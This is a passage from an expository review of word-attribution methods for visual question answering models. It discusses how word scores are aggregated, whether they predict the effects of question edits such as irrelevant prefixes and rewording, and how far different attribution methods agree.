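adjusted mean = (total + 0.10 m) / (n + m)

With m = 50, "what" stays at 0.20, "color" drops slightly to 0.48 and "spherical" falls to 0.13. The order is now "color", "what", "spherical", which differs from the rankings by total and by original mean.

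"Spherical" ranks first if m is below about 1.5, second if m is between about 1.5 and 12, and last if m is higher. By a standard statistical argument, m should be the variance of a word's scores between questions divided by the variance of the true averages between words. If the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.15, m is 4 and "spherical" comes second, with 0.33. Choosing 50 would make sense only if the true averages had a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between "what" and "color". If the ranking of a rare word matters, it would be better to write and score more questions that contain it.

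### What an average hides

Suppose a word scores +0.4 in half of its questions and −0.4 in the other half. Its total and mean are both zero, although it changes the probability of the answer by 40 percentage points every time. Averaging the absolute scores gives 0.4, which shows the size of the influence but not its direction.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) notes that common software tools rank features by their mean absolute score. All ten machine-learning developers in the first round of interviews used such rankings, though some noted that these rankings can miss a rare feature with a large influence. Okeson and colleagues suggest also looking at other statistics, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest scores, which can reveal a strong influence on just a few cases. In a further study, seven developers saw rankings by four statistics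 and became less certain that they understood the model, which seems reasonable given how much a single ranking leaves out.

Their examples are tables of census and health data, in which every feature has a value in every record. The total and the mean therefore rank the features identically, because n is the same for all of them. Dividing by frequency matters for words because most words are absent from most questions.

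With absolute scores, noise no longer cancels out. If "the" occurs 10,000 times and its scores are pure noise around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its signed total will typically be within about 5 of zero. But its absolute scores will add up to about 400, not far below the 500 for "color". Mor and colleagues warn that sums favour function words like "the" because many small, noisy scores add up. The example suggests that this applies mainly to absolute scores and counts, and much less to signed sums.

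An average can also mix different uses of a word. "Is" at the start of a question usually marks a yes-or-no question, but in "what color is the ball" it adds little information. If "is" scores 0.45 on average in 1,000 questions that begin with it, and 0.03 in 2,000 others, its overall mean is 0.17, which matches neither use. Separate averages by position would show the difference.

Other words occur almost entirely in one type of question. "Many" mostly follows "how" in counting questions, so its mean also reflects how the model handles those questions in general. The total credit that words share can also differ between types of question. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 and "red" 0.02 when the question is empty, and the real questions raise both to 0.80. The words of the yes-or-no question then share 0.40, while those of the colour question share 0.78. "Color" could have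 a higher mean than "is" for this reason alone. Comparing words within one type of question reduces the problem.

### Rules from text classification

Researchers have studied these choices in more detail for text classifiers than for VQA. Much of the work starts from LIME, which scores the words of a text by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of that text. LIME's procedure for choosing a few examples to show a user needs a measure of each word's importance over the whole dataset. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) gives the measure for text as the square root of the sum of the word's absolute scores, which ranks words in the same order as the sum itself. Van der Linden and colleagues expect this measure to unreasonably favour words such as "the" and "and".

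*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) gives a different formula for the same measure, the L2 norm of the word's scores. If a word occurs n times with the same score a each time, the total is n × a, the L2 norm is √n × a and the mean is a, so the L2 norm falls between the other two. In the invented example, the root of the total puts "what" ahead of "color", at 28.3 against 22.4. If each word's scores don't vary, the L2 norm puts "color" ahead, at 15.8 against 12.6.

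Van der Linden and colleagues list the assumptions behind each rule. LIME's measure assumes that more frequent words have more effect on the model. Averaging instead assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Both rules also assume that scores from different examples are comparable. This is doubtful, because the size of a score depends on how many words share the credit and on the output being explained.

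As a third option, Mor and colleagues multiply LIME's measure by a factor based on how a word's importance is spread over the classes. The factor is close to 1 if nearly all the importance falls in one class and close to 0 if it is spread widely. In a VQA classifier, this would lower the score of "what", because it occurs with all sorts of answers. But it would also lower the score of "color" unless "red", "blue" and the other colours counted as one class. The adjustment made little difference in Mor and colleagues' data, because most of the influential words were influential for only one class.

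Ahern and colleagues propose a rule, NormLIME, to make scores comparable. It averages a feature's absolute scores over the explanations that use the feature, weighting each score by its share of the total absolute score in that explanation. A score of 0.3 counts in full if it is the only nonzero score in the explanation, but counts as 0.075 if the absolute scores add up to 1.2. The method can also rank features separately for each predicted class, which in VQA would separate the scores for the answer "2" from those for "red".

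With NormLIME, a word that occurs only once can still rank near the top if it dominates its question. The evidence for NormLIME comes from images. Ahern and colleagues asked people which pictures best highlighted the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from the others. NormLIME received 939 of 1,660 votes, and LIME's own rule received 438. These votes measure plausibility, and the frequency problem is smaller with pixels than with words because every image has the same pixel positions.

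Mor and colleagues show how much the rules' rankings can differ on real text. They apply a method called Anchor to short documents. It marks a word as an anchor if the classifier would very probably make the same decision after random changes to the other words. They rank words by the square root of the number of times each is an anchor, by the proportion of its occurrences in which it is an anchor, and by a rule of their own. These are the top ten words for toy reviews that a classifier judged not to be spam.

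| Rule | Ten highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| Square root of the count | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small |
| Proportion of occurrences | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health |
| Mor and colleagues' rule | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price |

The lists based on the count and on the proportion have no words in common. The third rule's list shares six words with the count list and none with the proportion list. This rule treats the observed anchors as a mixture of real and mistaken ones. With the setting used for these lists, it scores a word by doubling its share of all anchors and subtracting its share of all other occurrences. A word with 2% of the anchors and 5% of the other occurrences scores −0.01, while one with 1% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other occurrences scores 0.019.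 Very rare words can't rank high, because their share of the anchors is tiny.

Some words barely change rank when the rule changes. For tweets about the coronavirus that a classifier judged positive, the same eight words, including "hand", "help" and "good", lead under both the count and the third rule. "Corona", however, drops from 15th to about 750th. A word that is both common and influential can therefore rank high under both rules, while the rank of a word that is merely common depends on the rule.

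Tests of which rule is best have produced conflicting results. Mor and colleagues report that averaging performed best in van der Linden and colleagues' experiment with two classes but worst in their own. Van der Linden and colleagues remove the highest-ranked words within each document, while Mor and colleagues remove only the 20 words at the top of the overall list and average the effect over all documents of the class, including those that contain none of these words. Rare words can hardly affect that average. If "spherical" occurs in 2 of 10,000 questions, removing it can't lower the average probability by more than 0.0002, even if the model depends on it completely in both. The poor result for averaging is therefore partly due to the test, which measures something closer to total influence.

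### Rankings of question words

Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked the words in VQA questions by how often each received the top attribution, without dividing by how often the word occurred. The first six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers needed the ranking for a test that deletes all but the highest-ranked words from every question and measures the model's accuracy. The undivided count suits this test because keeping a common word affects more questions than keeping a rare one.

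The ranking is less suitable for showing that the model relies more on generic words than on informative ones. "What" and "is" have many chances to come top because they are common, while the top positions that go to nouns are spread over thousands of different words. But the ranking doesn't only reflect frequency, since "the" is missing from the first six and "color" comes first although it is presumably much rarer than "what".

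Dividing by occurrences would separate the two effects, but only if the researchers counted just the occurrences in questions they scored. They left out questions where emptying the question doesn't change the top answer. If "is" occurs mostly in those questions, dividing by its frequency in the full dataset would make its rate too low.

Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, calculated each word's total attribution and that total divided by the word's frequency. He applied IG, with an empty question as the baseline, to a classifier similar to the one Mudrakarta and colleagues studied. Halbe wanted to find phrases that would mislead models answering questions from blind people about their own photographs. The dataset of such questions has only 4,319 validation examples, which he considered too few for judging the importance of content-free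 words, so he used the 214,354 validation questions of the second version of the VQA dataset.

Halbe considered only content-free words, such as prepositions and determiners, because adding them to a question doesn't change its meaning. He reports that "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently receive high attribution. He doesn't print the two rankings side by side or give the scores behind them, so readers can't tell how much dividing by frequency changed the order. Because he excluded nouns and colour words, readers also can't tell whether these five words outrank them.

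Four of the five words are also among the first six listed by Mudrakarta and colleagues. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model or one version of the dataset, but it is weaker than it looks because there are few content-free words to choose from and both analyses used a summary that favours common ones. Halbe also used averages, and the agreement would be more informative if he had reported which words ranked high on them.

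*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) shows frequency and average influence separately for six newer models, published between 2022 and 2025, that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. It includes a word cloud for each model and dataset, in which a word's size shows how often it occurs and its colour shows its mean Shapley value for the correct answer. Unlike in a ranked list, readers can see when an average comes from only a few occurrences, because the word is small. They still can't see when positive and negative scores cancel out.

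The stronger models tended to give common words positive averages, although "video" was sometimes negative. The words with high values were often specific to a dataset, such as "cylinder" and "cube" in a collection of short clips and "left", "right" and "counter" in one filmed in kitchens. Pollard and Wray saw no obvious bias towards nouns or verbs, but they judged this by looking at word clouds and could easily have missed a moderate difference between parts of speech.

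The samples were also small, because Shapley values take so much computation. Each dataset contributed 50 or 60 questions, with about 1,700 to 6,700 words in total, more than half of which came from the answer options. A high average for "cylinder" may therefore show that the model used the word to tell the options apart, rather than that it relied on the word in the question.

Generic words lead the rankings from 2018 and 2020, while names of objects stand out in the word clouds of 2025. This difference doesn't show that newer models make better use of informative words, because the studies compiled their results differently. Mudrakarta and colleagues counted how often each word took a top position, which favours common words, Halbe left out informative words altogether, and Pollard and Wray averaged the scores. A noun like "cylinder" could have had an equally high average in the older classifiers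 without appearing on the 2018 or 2020 list. Finding out whether the models have changed would require calculating the same summary for old and new models on the same questions.

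## Do the scores predict what happens when the question is changed?

Testing whether word scores predict the answer to a different question requires editing the question and running the model again. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this in three ways with the Kazemi and Elqursh classifier. The classifier scored 61.1% on the validation questions of the first VQA dataset, compared with 66.7% for the best system at the time.

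The accuracy figures below cover the whole validation set, including the questions that contributed no word scores because the model's top answer stays the same when all their words are removed.

### Keeping only the high-scoring words

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the model after deleting all but the highest-ranked words from each question. Accuracy rose almost steadily as they raised the number of allowed words from 0 to 5,305. With "color" as the only allowed word, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy.

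That result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy even when the questions were empty. In absolute terms, it scored about 27% with no words, and half of its original accuracy is about 30.6%. If "color" brought it just past half, the word added only about 3.5 percentage points.

The word "color" could still matter a lot in the questions that contain it. Questions without it became empty in this test, so the whole gain came from questions with it. If those were a tenth of the dataset, an overall gain of 3.5 points would mean a gain of 35 points on those questions.

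The test also does not compare attribution with other rankings. Keeping the most frequent words might have preserved accuracy just as well, so the curve shows how few words the model needs but not that attribution is a good way to find them.

Mudrakarta and colleagues take the result for empty questions as a sign that the model relies largely on the image. But they never removed the image, so the result doesn't show whether the model used it or gave default answers. A classifier that answered "yes" to every empty question would be right fairly often. In Hessel and Lee's comparison, always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% on the second version of the dataset. Guessing was probably easier on the first version, because the second pairs questions with similar images that need different answers. Default answers could therefore explain most or even all of the 27%. Giving the model empty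 questions with randomly chosen images would help test this, because any remaining accuracy could not have come from the right image.

### Adding phrases that change nothing

A stricter test of the scores is to use them to decide how to edit the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three phrases from generic words with high scores and put them in front of every question. For comparison, they did the same with three phrases whose words had low scores.

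| Phrase before the question | Words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 4 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 5 | 31.7% |
| All three of the above | | 19% |
| "tell me" | 2 | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 2 | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | 4 | 49.8% |
| All three comparison phrases | | 46.9% |

In the rows for three phrases, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each phrase in turn. No single phrase brings accuracy down to 19%.

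The comparison phrases are mostly shorter, which could explain part of the difference. The fairest pair is "in not many words" and "answer this for me", which have four words each. Their accuracies still differ by 17 points, so length can't explain all of it.

It's less clear that the high scores are predictive. "In not a lot of words" contains none of the six top-ranked words, yet starting questions with it lowered the model's accuracy by almost 26 points. Lower-ranked words may have enough influence to cause this drop, or the model may perform badly when a question opens unusually. Phrases made from equally common words with low scores would have been a better control. Still, the scores did help to find harmful phrases, which is the paper's best evidence that they predict anything about new questions.

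Halbe tried similar phrases on VizWiz, the dataset of blind people's questions about their photographs. He tested Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge. Many of these photographs don't show what the person is asking about, so "unanswerable" is often the right answer.

| Input to Pythia | Accuracy | "Unanswerable" replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 53% | 58% |
| With "guide me on this" | 47.8% | 74.28% |
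| With "answer this for me" | 46.27% | 82.66% |
| With "in not a lot of words" | 44.66% | 85.15% |
| With "what is the answer to" | 43.46% | 86.10% |
| With "in not many words" | 42.29% | 91.3% |
| With the last two phrases combined | 38.16% | 97.06% |
| Empty question | 35.43% | not reported |

The drops are smaller than those of 2018, but Pythia also gained less from the question. Its accuracy was only about 18 points higher with the real question than with an empty one, compared with 34 points for the older classifier. The phrase "in not many words" removed 61% of that gain for Pythia and 84% for the older model.

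Pythia answered "unanswerable" 97% of the time, so most of its remaining accuracy must come from questions where that answer was correct. A needless "unanswerable" fails a blind user, though it is probably safer than a confident wrong answer.

These results are weak evidence about whether attribution is faithful, because Halbe computed the scores with a different classifier on the second VQA dataset. Pythia had been trained on that dataset before VizWiz, so it may have learned some of the same patterns as the classifier. But he also tested a model with the Kazemi and Elqursh design that had been trained only on VizWiz. Its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 42.1% with the worst phrase at the start of the question, and to 38.44% with the worst phrase at the end, which is almost exactly its result for empty questions. The phrases evidently reduce the accuracy of several models. To test the scores,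 one would need to compute them on the model that receives the edited questions.

The phrases' effects also don't closely match the scores. "Answer this for me" was a comparison phrase in 2018, but it lowered Pythia's result by almost 7 points. It contains "this", one of Halbe's five high-scoring words, but "In not a lot of words" contains none of the five and caused a larger drop.

### Replacing words

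If nouns often have low scores, replacing them should rarely change the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a word that consistently scored low, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet", and repeated this for ten words. On average, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

Judging by the result for empty questions, the model would have kept up to about 44% of its correct answers with no question at all, so 75.6% is less extreme than it first appears. Many of the new questions also have no right answer, and for a picture of a single red ball, "red" is a reasonable response to "what color is the tweet". The average does not show whether answers changed more often when the original subject had a high score, which would have tested the scores directly.

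On VizWiz, replacing words with low-scoring ones mostly produced "unanswerable". Halbe concludes that Pythia doesn't rely too much on the image. But Pythia already gave that reply to 58% of the original questions, and he doesn't report how many answers changed, so the apparent conflict with the 2018 result may not be real. Pythia was also trained on data in which "unanswerable" was often correct. A classifier trained on the first VQA dataset, where people wrote questions to fit the pictures, was much less likely to learn that reply.

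Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2023), in *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, replaced words without using attribution scores. They took the replacements from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and tested the ViLT model. On the second VQA dataset, replacing verbs with synonyms lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 64.1%. Replacing adjectives with synonyms lowered it from 75.1% to 56.9%, about as much as deleting a random noun, which lowered it from 76.9% to 59.1%.

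That comparison is unfair to the model, because the database's synonyms often don't fit the sentence. "Is this a hot dog?" became "Is this a raging dog?", and "happy" became "felicitous". Other edits changed the right answer. When the question about what a woman was wearing on her head became one about her throat, the model sensibly changed its answer from "helmet" to "nothing", but accuracy measured against the original answers counts that as an error. Stoikou and colleagues therefore also looked at individual answers. They found, for example, that the model's answer often stayed the same when "gray" or "silver" was replaced with a very different colour, but changed when "red" or "green" was replaced. With scores for these colour words, they could have checked whether attribution predicts the difference.

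### Deleting the low-scoring words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted the words that seemed not to matter and looked at what was left. They scored each word by gradient times input, deleted the lowest-scoring one and rescored the shorter question. They repeated this as long as the model's answer stayed the same. To find the shortest possible version, they also tried deleting other low-scoring words at each step. Their VQA model had the same design as the one Mudrakarta's group studied.

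When "What color is the flower?" was shortened to "flower?", the model still answered "yellow", and its confidence fell only from 0.827 to 0.819. On average, the shortened questions had 2.3 words, and the model's confidence tended to rise slightly. But on questions that the model had answered correctly, human accuracy was 76.1% with the full question and 40.6% with the shortened one.

The procedure stops before the answer changes, so the unchanged answers aren't evidence for the scores. The procedure does show that the first set of scores is a poor guide to a series of deletions. In a question about a text, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after only the lowest-scoring word was deleted. Correct occlusion scores can change just as abruptly, as in the earlier example of "color" and "shade", where deleting one word makes the other essential.

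Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach it to assign low confidence to answers based on fragments. They therefore trained it further to spread its probability over many answers when given shortened questions. Accuracy on normal questions barely changed, the average fragment grew from 2.3 to 2.9 words, and human accuracy on the fragments rose to 51.9%. The flower question now shrank only to "What color is flower?". Training on randomly shortened questions did not have this effect.

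Pythia behaved differently when Halbe used the same approach on VizWiz. With about half the words removed, its accuracy was close to 46% and it labelled 72% of the questions unanswerable, which is a reasonable response to a question that no longer makes sense.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Insertion and deletion tests use these experiments to evaluate a whole ranking of words. A deletion test removes words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the words in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

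In the invented dog-counting model from the first section, for example, the order of the word scores for the answer "2" is "many", "how", "dogs".

| Test | Start | After 1 word | After 2 words | After 3 words | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest first | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Deletion, lowest first | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Insertion, highest first | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

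The ranking passes both tests. However, deleting "dogs" last raises the probability of "2", because "dogs" supports the rival answer "brown" more strongly. Every ranking has the same start and end points, so a three-word question has only two informative points. On short questions, many different rankings will get similar results.

Researchers still use these tests. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) applies them to image regions. Its preferred baseline is a blurred image, which lacks most of the detail but is closer to natural images than a blank or random one. There is no equally obvious way to blur a question.

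### Questions unlike the training data

An edited question, like an empty one, may change the answer partly because it is unfamiliar to the model, and not only because information is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect of unfamiliarity can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour. A classifier trained on intact photographs scored 76.68% on clean photographs but only 0.5% on the damaged ones. A new classifier trained on damaged photographs scored 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, but the first classifier couldn't use it.

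ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the highest-scoring inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. On three image datasets, removing the inputs scored highest by gradients, guided backpropagation or IG reduced accuracy no more than random removal did.

Besides taking computing time, retraining changes the model under study. The new model may learn to use words that the old one ignored, so its accuracy can stay high even if the scores correctly described the old model. It can also learn from the positions of the gaps, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out for missing pixels. In a question, "what ___ is the ball" could reveal that the missing word was "color". *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that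 the test favours blurry image attributions, a bias with no clear equivalent for words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output. But the model's response to an unfamiliar input may depend on its random starting weights or its designers' settings, whereas people expect a word score to reflect what the model learned from data.

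They therefore keep the same model for testing but change how it trains. Each text appears once in full and once with at least half of its words removed at random, with the same correct label. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. After this training, explanations often did worse on the standard tests, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had made those tests too easy.

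Hase and colleagues also found that IG did worse on these tests than a random search with the same limit on computation. This is weaker evidence against IG than it sounds, because the search optimises the test result directly by trying many sets of words and keeping the one that does best.

Hase and colleagues train models to give the original answer when shown a fragment, while Feng and colleagues train them to be uncertain. A deletion test would probably give quite different results on the two models, even though fragments would be familiar inputs for both. For VQA, uncertainty often seems the better aim, because nobody can tell from "flower?" what the person wants to know, whereas half a film review may still show whether the critic liked the film.

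The objection is weaker for added phrases, because a person could easily ask a system to answer "in not many words", and a system that then fails has a fault whatever the cause. But the failure is uncertain evidence for the scores, since it might come from unfamiliar phrasing rather than from the influence the scores measured.

### Wording tests on vision-language models

The question edits of 2018 and 2020 showed that models ignored important words and reacted to irrelevant ones. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure the reaction to irrelevant words. Many vision-language models have this weakness, though the loss of accuracy is usually smaller than with the old prefixes.

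The closest parallel to those prefixes is in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), which adds unrelated text from Wikipedia after the question. This generally lowers accuracy and shifts answers towards "no". The effect is stronger when a sentence before the added text suggests that it might concern the image. A Wikipedia passage is a much bigger distraction than "in not many words", so the result doesn't show whether the old phrases would still work. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports large losses when a false caption precedes a question about a video, but unlike a content-free phrase, the caption gives the model wrong information.

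Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added unnecessary details to 1,000 questions from the second VQA dataset, such as the shape of a dessert or where a woman was standing. They used human answers to check that the details hadn't changed the questions' meaning. On yes-or-no and number questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a 0.26% gain to a 13.07% loss. Gemini-1.5-Flash had the largest loss, on details it had written itself. GPT-4o lost up to 8.22%, but its answers didn't change significantly when it had written the details. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

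Other tests keep the meaning and change only the wording. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) had a language model reword each question ten times. On a benchmark called NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for 67% of the questions. The share of individual rewordings that change the answer could be much lower than a third. If each had an independent 4% chance of changing it, about 66% of the questions would keep the same answer across all ten. The model was right on 85% of the stable questions, which implies about 66% on the others. Some of the instability therefore comes from questions that are difficult for the model anyway.

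Average accuracy can hide these changes. *OpenView* (2025), a benchmark about what lies outside the picture, reports that GPT-5 scored 59.74% on the original questions and 59.57% after rewording. This is good evidence that rewording doesn't make GPT-5 worse overall, but individual answers may still have changed. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four systems for medical slides, rewording had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers, so about as many answers must have become right as became wrong.

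How often rewording a question changes the answer varies greatly between models and kinds of edit. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests medical and general models, the share of changed answers differs by a factor of 11 between models on the same benchmark. Swapping single words changes the fewest answers, and switching between phrasings about presence and absence changes the most, even when the meaning stays the same. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests different wordings of simple colour questions and finds an average agreement of 93.9% in its three main models, but 80% in InternVL-26B.

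The same paper also has a test closer to replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical", in which the question asks for the smaller of two objects instead of the larger. Agreement falls to between 48% and 54%, which the paper takes as a sign that the models match keywords instead of comparing sizes. Agreement would be near 0% or 100% if the models always ignored the new word or always understood it, so the result suggests that the word affects the answer, but unreliably. Pollard and Wray found a stronger form of insensitivity in multiple-choice video models, where masking the entire question often made little difference.

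Moving a question can change a model's answers even when the wording stays the same. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) moves the question from after the image to before it, which lowers accuracy on four of five models. With the question first, LLaVA-1.5, an older model, answers "yes" to everything. Word scores from one layout may therefore not apply to the other.

These tests measure how rewording affects answers, not whether attribution could have predicted the effect. In *PSF-Med*, the distance between the embeddings of a question and its reworded version helps predict whether the answer will change, without any word scores. Attribution would therefore be worth computing for this purpose only if it predicted changes better than that distance does.

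## Do different methods give the same ranking?

Mudrakarta and colleagues found that generic words such as "what" and "how" got most of the high scores, while many nouns scored very low. A year earlier, Kim and Zhang (2017), in *Visual Explanations from Hadamard Product in Multimodal Deep Networks*, had reported the reverse for another VQA classifier. In their example questions, nouns scored high, and question words, verbs, adjectives and articles scored lower. Kim and Zhang thought the bias towards nouns limits the model's ability to draw inferences, while Mudrakarta and colleagues thought their model relied on nouns too little.

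### Two opposite rankings of question words

Kim and Zhang's classifier, MLB, turns the question into a list of numbers, Q, and the relevant parts of the image into another list of the same length, V. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, an operation called the Hadamard product, and a final layer converts the result, F, into answer probabilities. To score the words, Kim and Zhang start from the distance between Q and F:

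D = ½ Σₖ (Qₖ − Fₖ)²

The gradient method holds F constant, takes the gradient of D with respect to each word's embedding, and sums the absolute values across the embedding's dimensions to score the word. It then subtracts the question's average word score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation.

This calculation leaves out the final layer, so the scores don't directly explain the answer. Suppose "what" changes only the first entry of Q and "donut" only the second, both at a rate of 1. If Q is (0.2, 0.8) and V is (0.5, 0.5), then F is (0.1, 0.4), and before standardising "what" scores 0.1 and "donut" 0.4. But if the final layer doesn't use the second entry of F, "donut" can't affect the answer unless it also changes V.

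The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Kim and Zhang | Mudrakarta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MLB | Kazemi and Elqursh classifier |
| Quantity explained | Distance between Q and F | Probability of the top answer |
| Method | Gradient at the real question | Integrated gradients |
| Baseline | None | Empty question, same image |
| Sign of the scores | Lost, because of absolute values | Kept |
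| Scaling within a question | Average set to zero | Division by the largest absolute score |
| Evidence | Example questions | Examples and a count of top-scoring words |

Any of these differences could have reversed the ranking, and it isn't clear from the two studies which one did. Finding out would require applying both methods to both models on the same questions, then changing one setting at a time. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because Kim and Zhang give no counts over a dataset and their examples may not be typical.

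### Agreement on the same model

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on the same model. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to sort news texts into four topics, then scored the words with the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from a sample of word subsets).

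Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text, for each pair of methods. Feature agreement is the share of these words that both lists contain. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both lists. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, which they read as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words, but the measure is very strict. For example, the lists "red, ball, color" and "ball, color, red" contain the same words but have a rank agreement of zero.

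Feature agreement, a more informative measure, was 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input, one of the better pairs. Two random lists of 11 words from a text of 44 would share a quarter of their words on average, so 0.61 is well above chance, but about four of the 11 words still differ. When Krishna and colleagues compared the rankings of all the words, LIME's correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6 and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods agreed better with one another, although IG agreed somewhat less with the rest.

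Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For F = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (3, 10). The output responds more to a small change in x₁, but x₂ contributes more to its value. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split on data with seven features for each criminal defendant. Gradient times input agreed closely with IG, and the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

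VQA questions are much shorter than news texts, so methods might agree more on them. Krishna and colleagues found less disagreement on tabular data, which had few features, than on text. But chance agreement is also higher for short questions. Two random choices of three words from a seven-word question share 43% of their words on average, so an overlap of one half would be weak evidence that two methods agree.

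*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared methods by their performance on five tests rather than by their agreement with one another. Three tests measure how well the scores match the words that people marked, how well they predict the model's confidence, and how fast performance falls when the highest-scoring words are masked. The other two check whether similar internal activity leads to similar scores, one across models and the other across texts. The study covered three text tasks and three types of model, but did not include IG.

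The largest differences came from the rule for merging embedding dimensions. For BERT on pairs of sentences, gradient times input scored an average of 0.364 out of 1 when the researchers averaged over dimensions, and 0.796 when they used the L2 norm. Occlusion scored 0.523 and sampled Shapley values 0.479. Changing the merging rule shifted the average about ten times as much as switching from occlusion to Shapley values. The absolute values in Kim and Zhang's method are therefore a plausible explanation for the conflict over nouns.

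The averages combine faithfulness with plausibility, because they include the match with human judgment. They also produce at least one odd result. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517 and occlusion only 0.323, although occlusion directly measures how the model responds to losing a word. On the masking test alone, gradient-based methods did best, but methods that did well on it did not always match human judgment well.

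### Scores after randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that a method for finding faults in a model must respond when the weights change, because the weights contain what the model has learned. In the linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the scores. They test methods by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the scores before and after. They do this for the whole network at once, progressively through its layers, or in one layer at a time. A second test compares the scores for a normal model with those for a model trained on shuffled labels.

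The best-known result comes from images. Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps from guided backpropagation do not depend on the model's weights or its training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a later test on an image classifier in which the correlation between the original and new IG maps fell close to zero once the last layer's weights were randomized.

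*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the data. It tests models on pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, after training them to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlight the relevant object, and both give visibly different maps for a random model. The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer either method. An unchanged map may therefore come from a picture with only one prominent object, where almost any model would respond most to the same pixels.

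Passing the test is weak evidence for a method. A program that gave every word a new random score on each run would pass, since its scores for the trained and random models would be unrelated. Failing is more informative, because a method that gives the same ranking for both models, such as one that scores words by their rarity, can't be describing what the trained model learned.

The same test would be easy to run on the words of VQA questions, but it would need many questions. In a five-word question, the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single high correlation could easily be due to chance. The image results don't discredit Kim and Zhang's word scores, because Kim and Zhang used guided backpropagation only in the network that processes the picture.

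### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues' planted words provide a stronger test because the right answer is known. Models trained with these words classified at least 99.7% of the artificial test texts correctly, while models trained without them did no better than guessing, at 50%. The researchers also made the task harder by planting two words whose order determined the label, so neither word was informative alone.

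This table shows the share of planted words in short film reviews that each method ranked at the top, meaning first for a single word and in the top two for a pair. The IG results are for the output before its conversion to a probability.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
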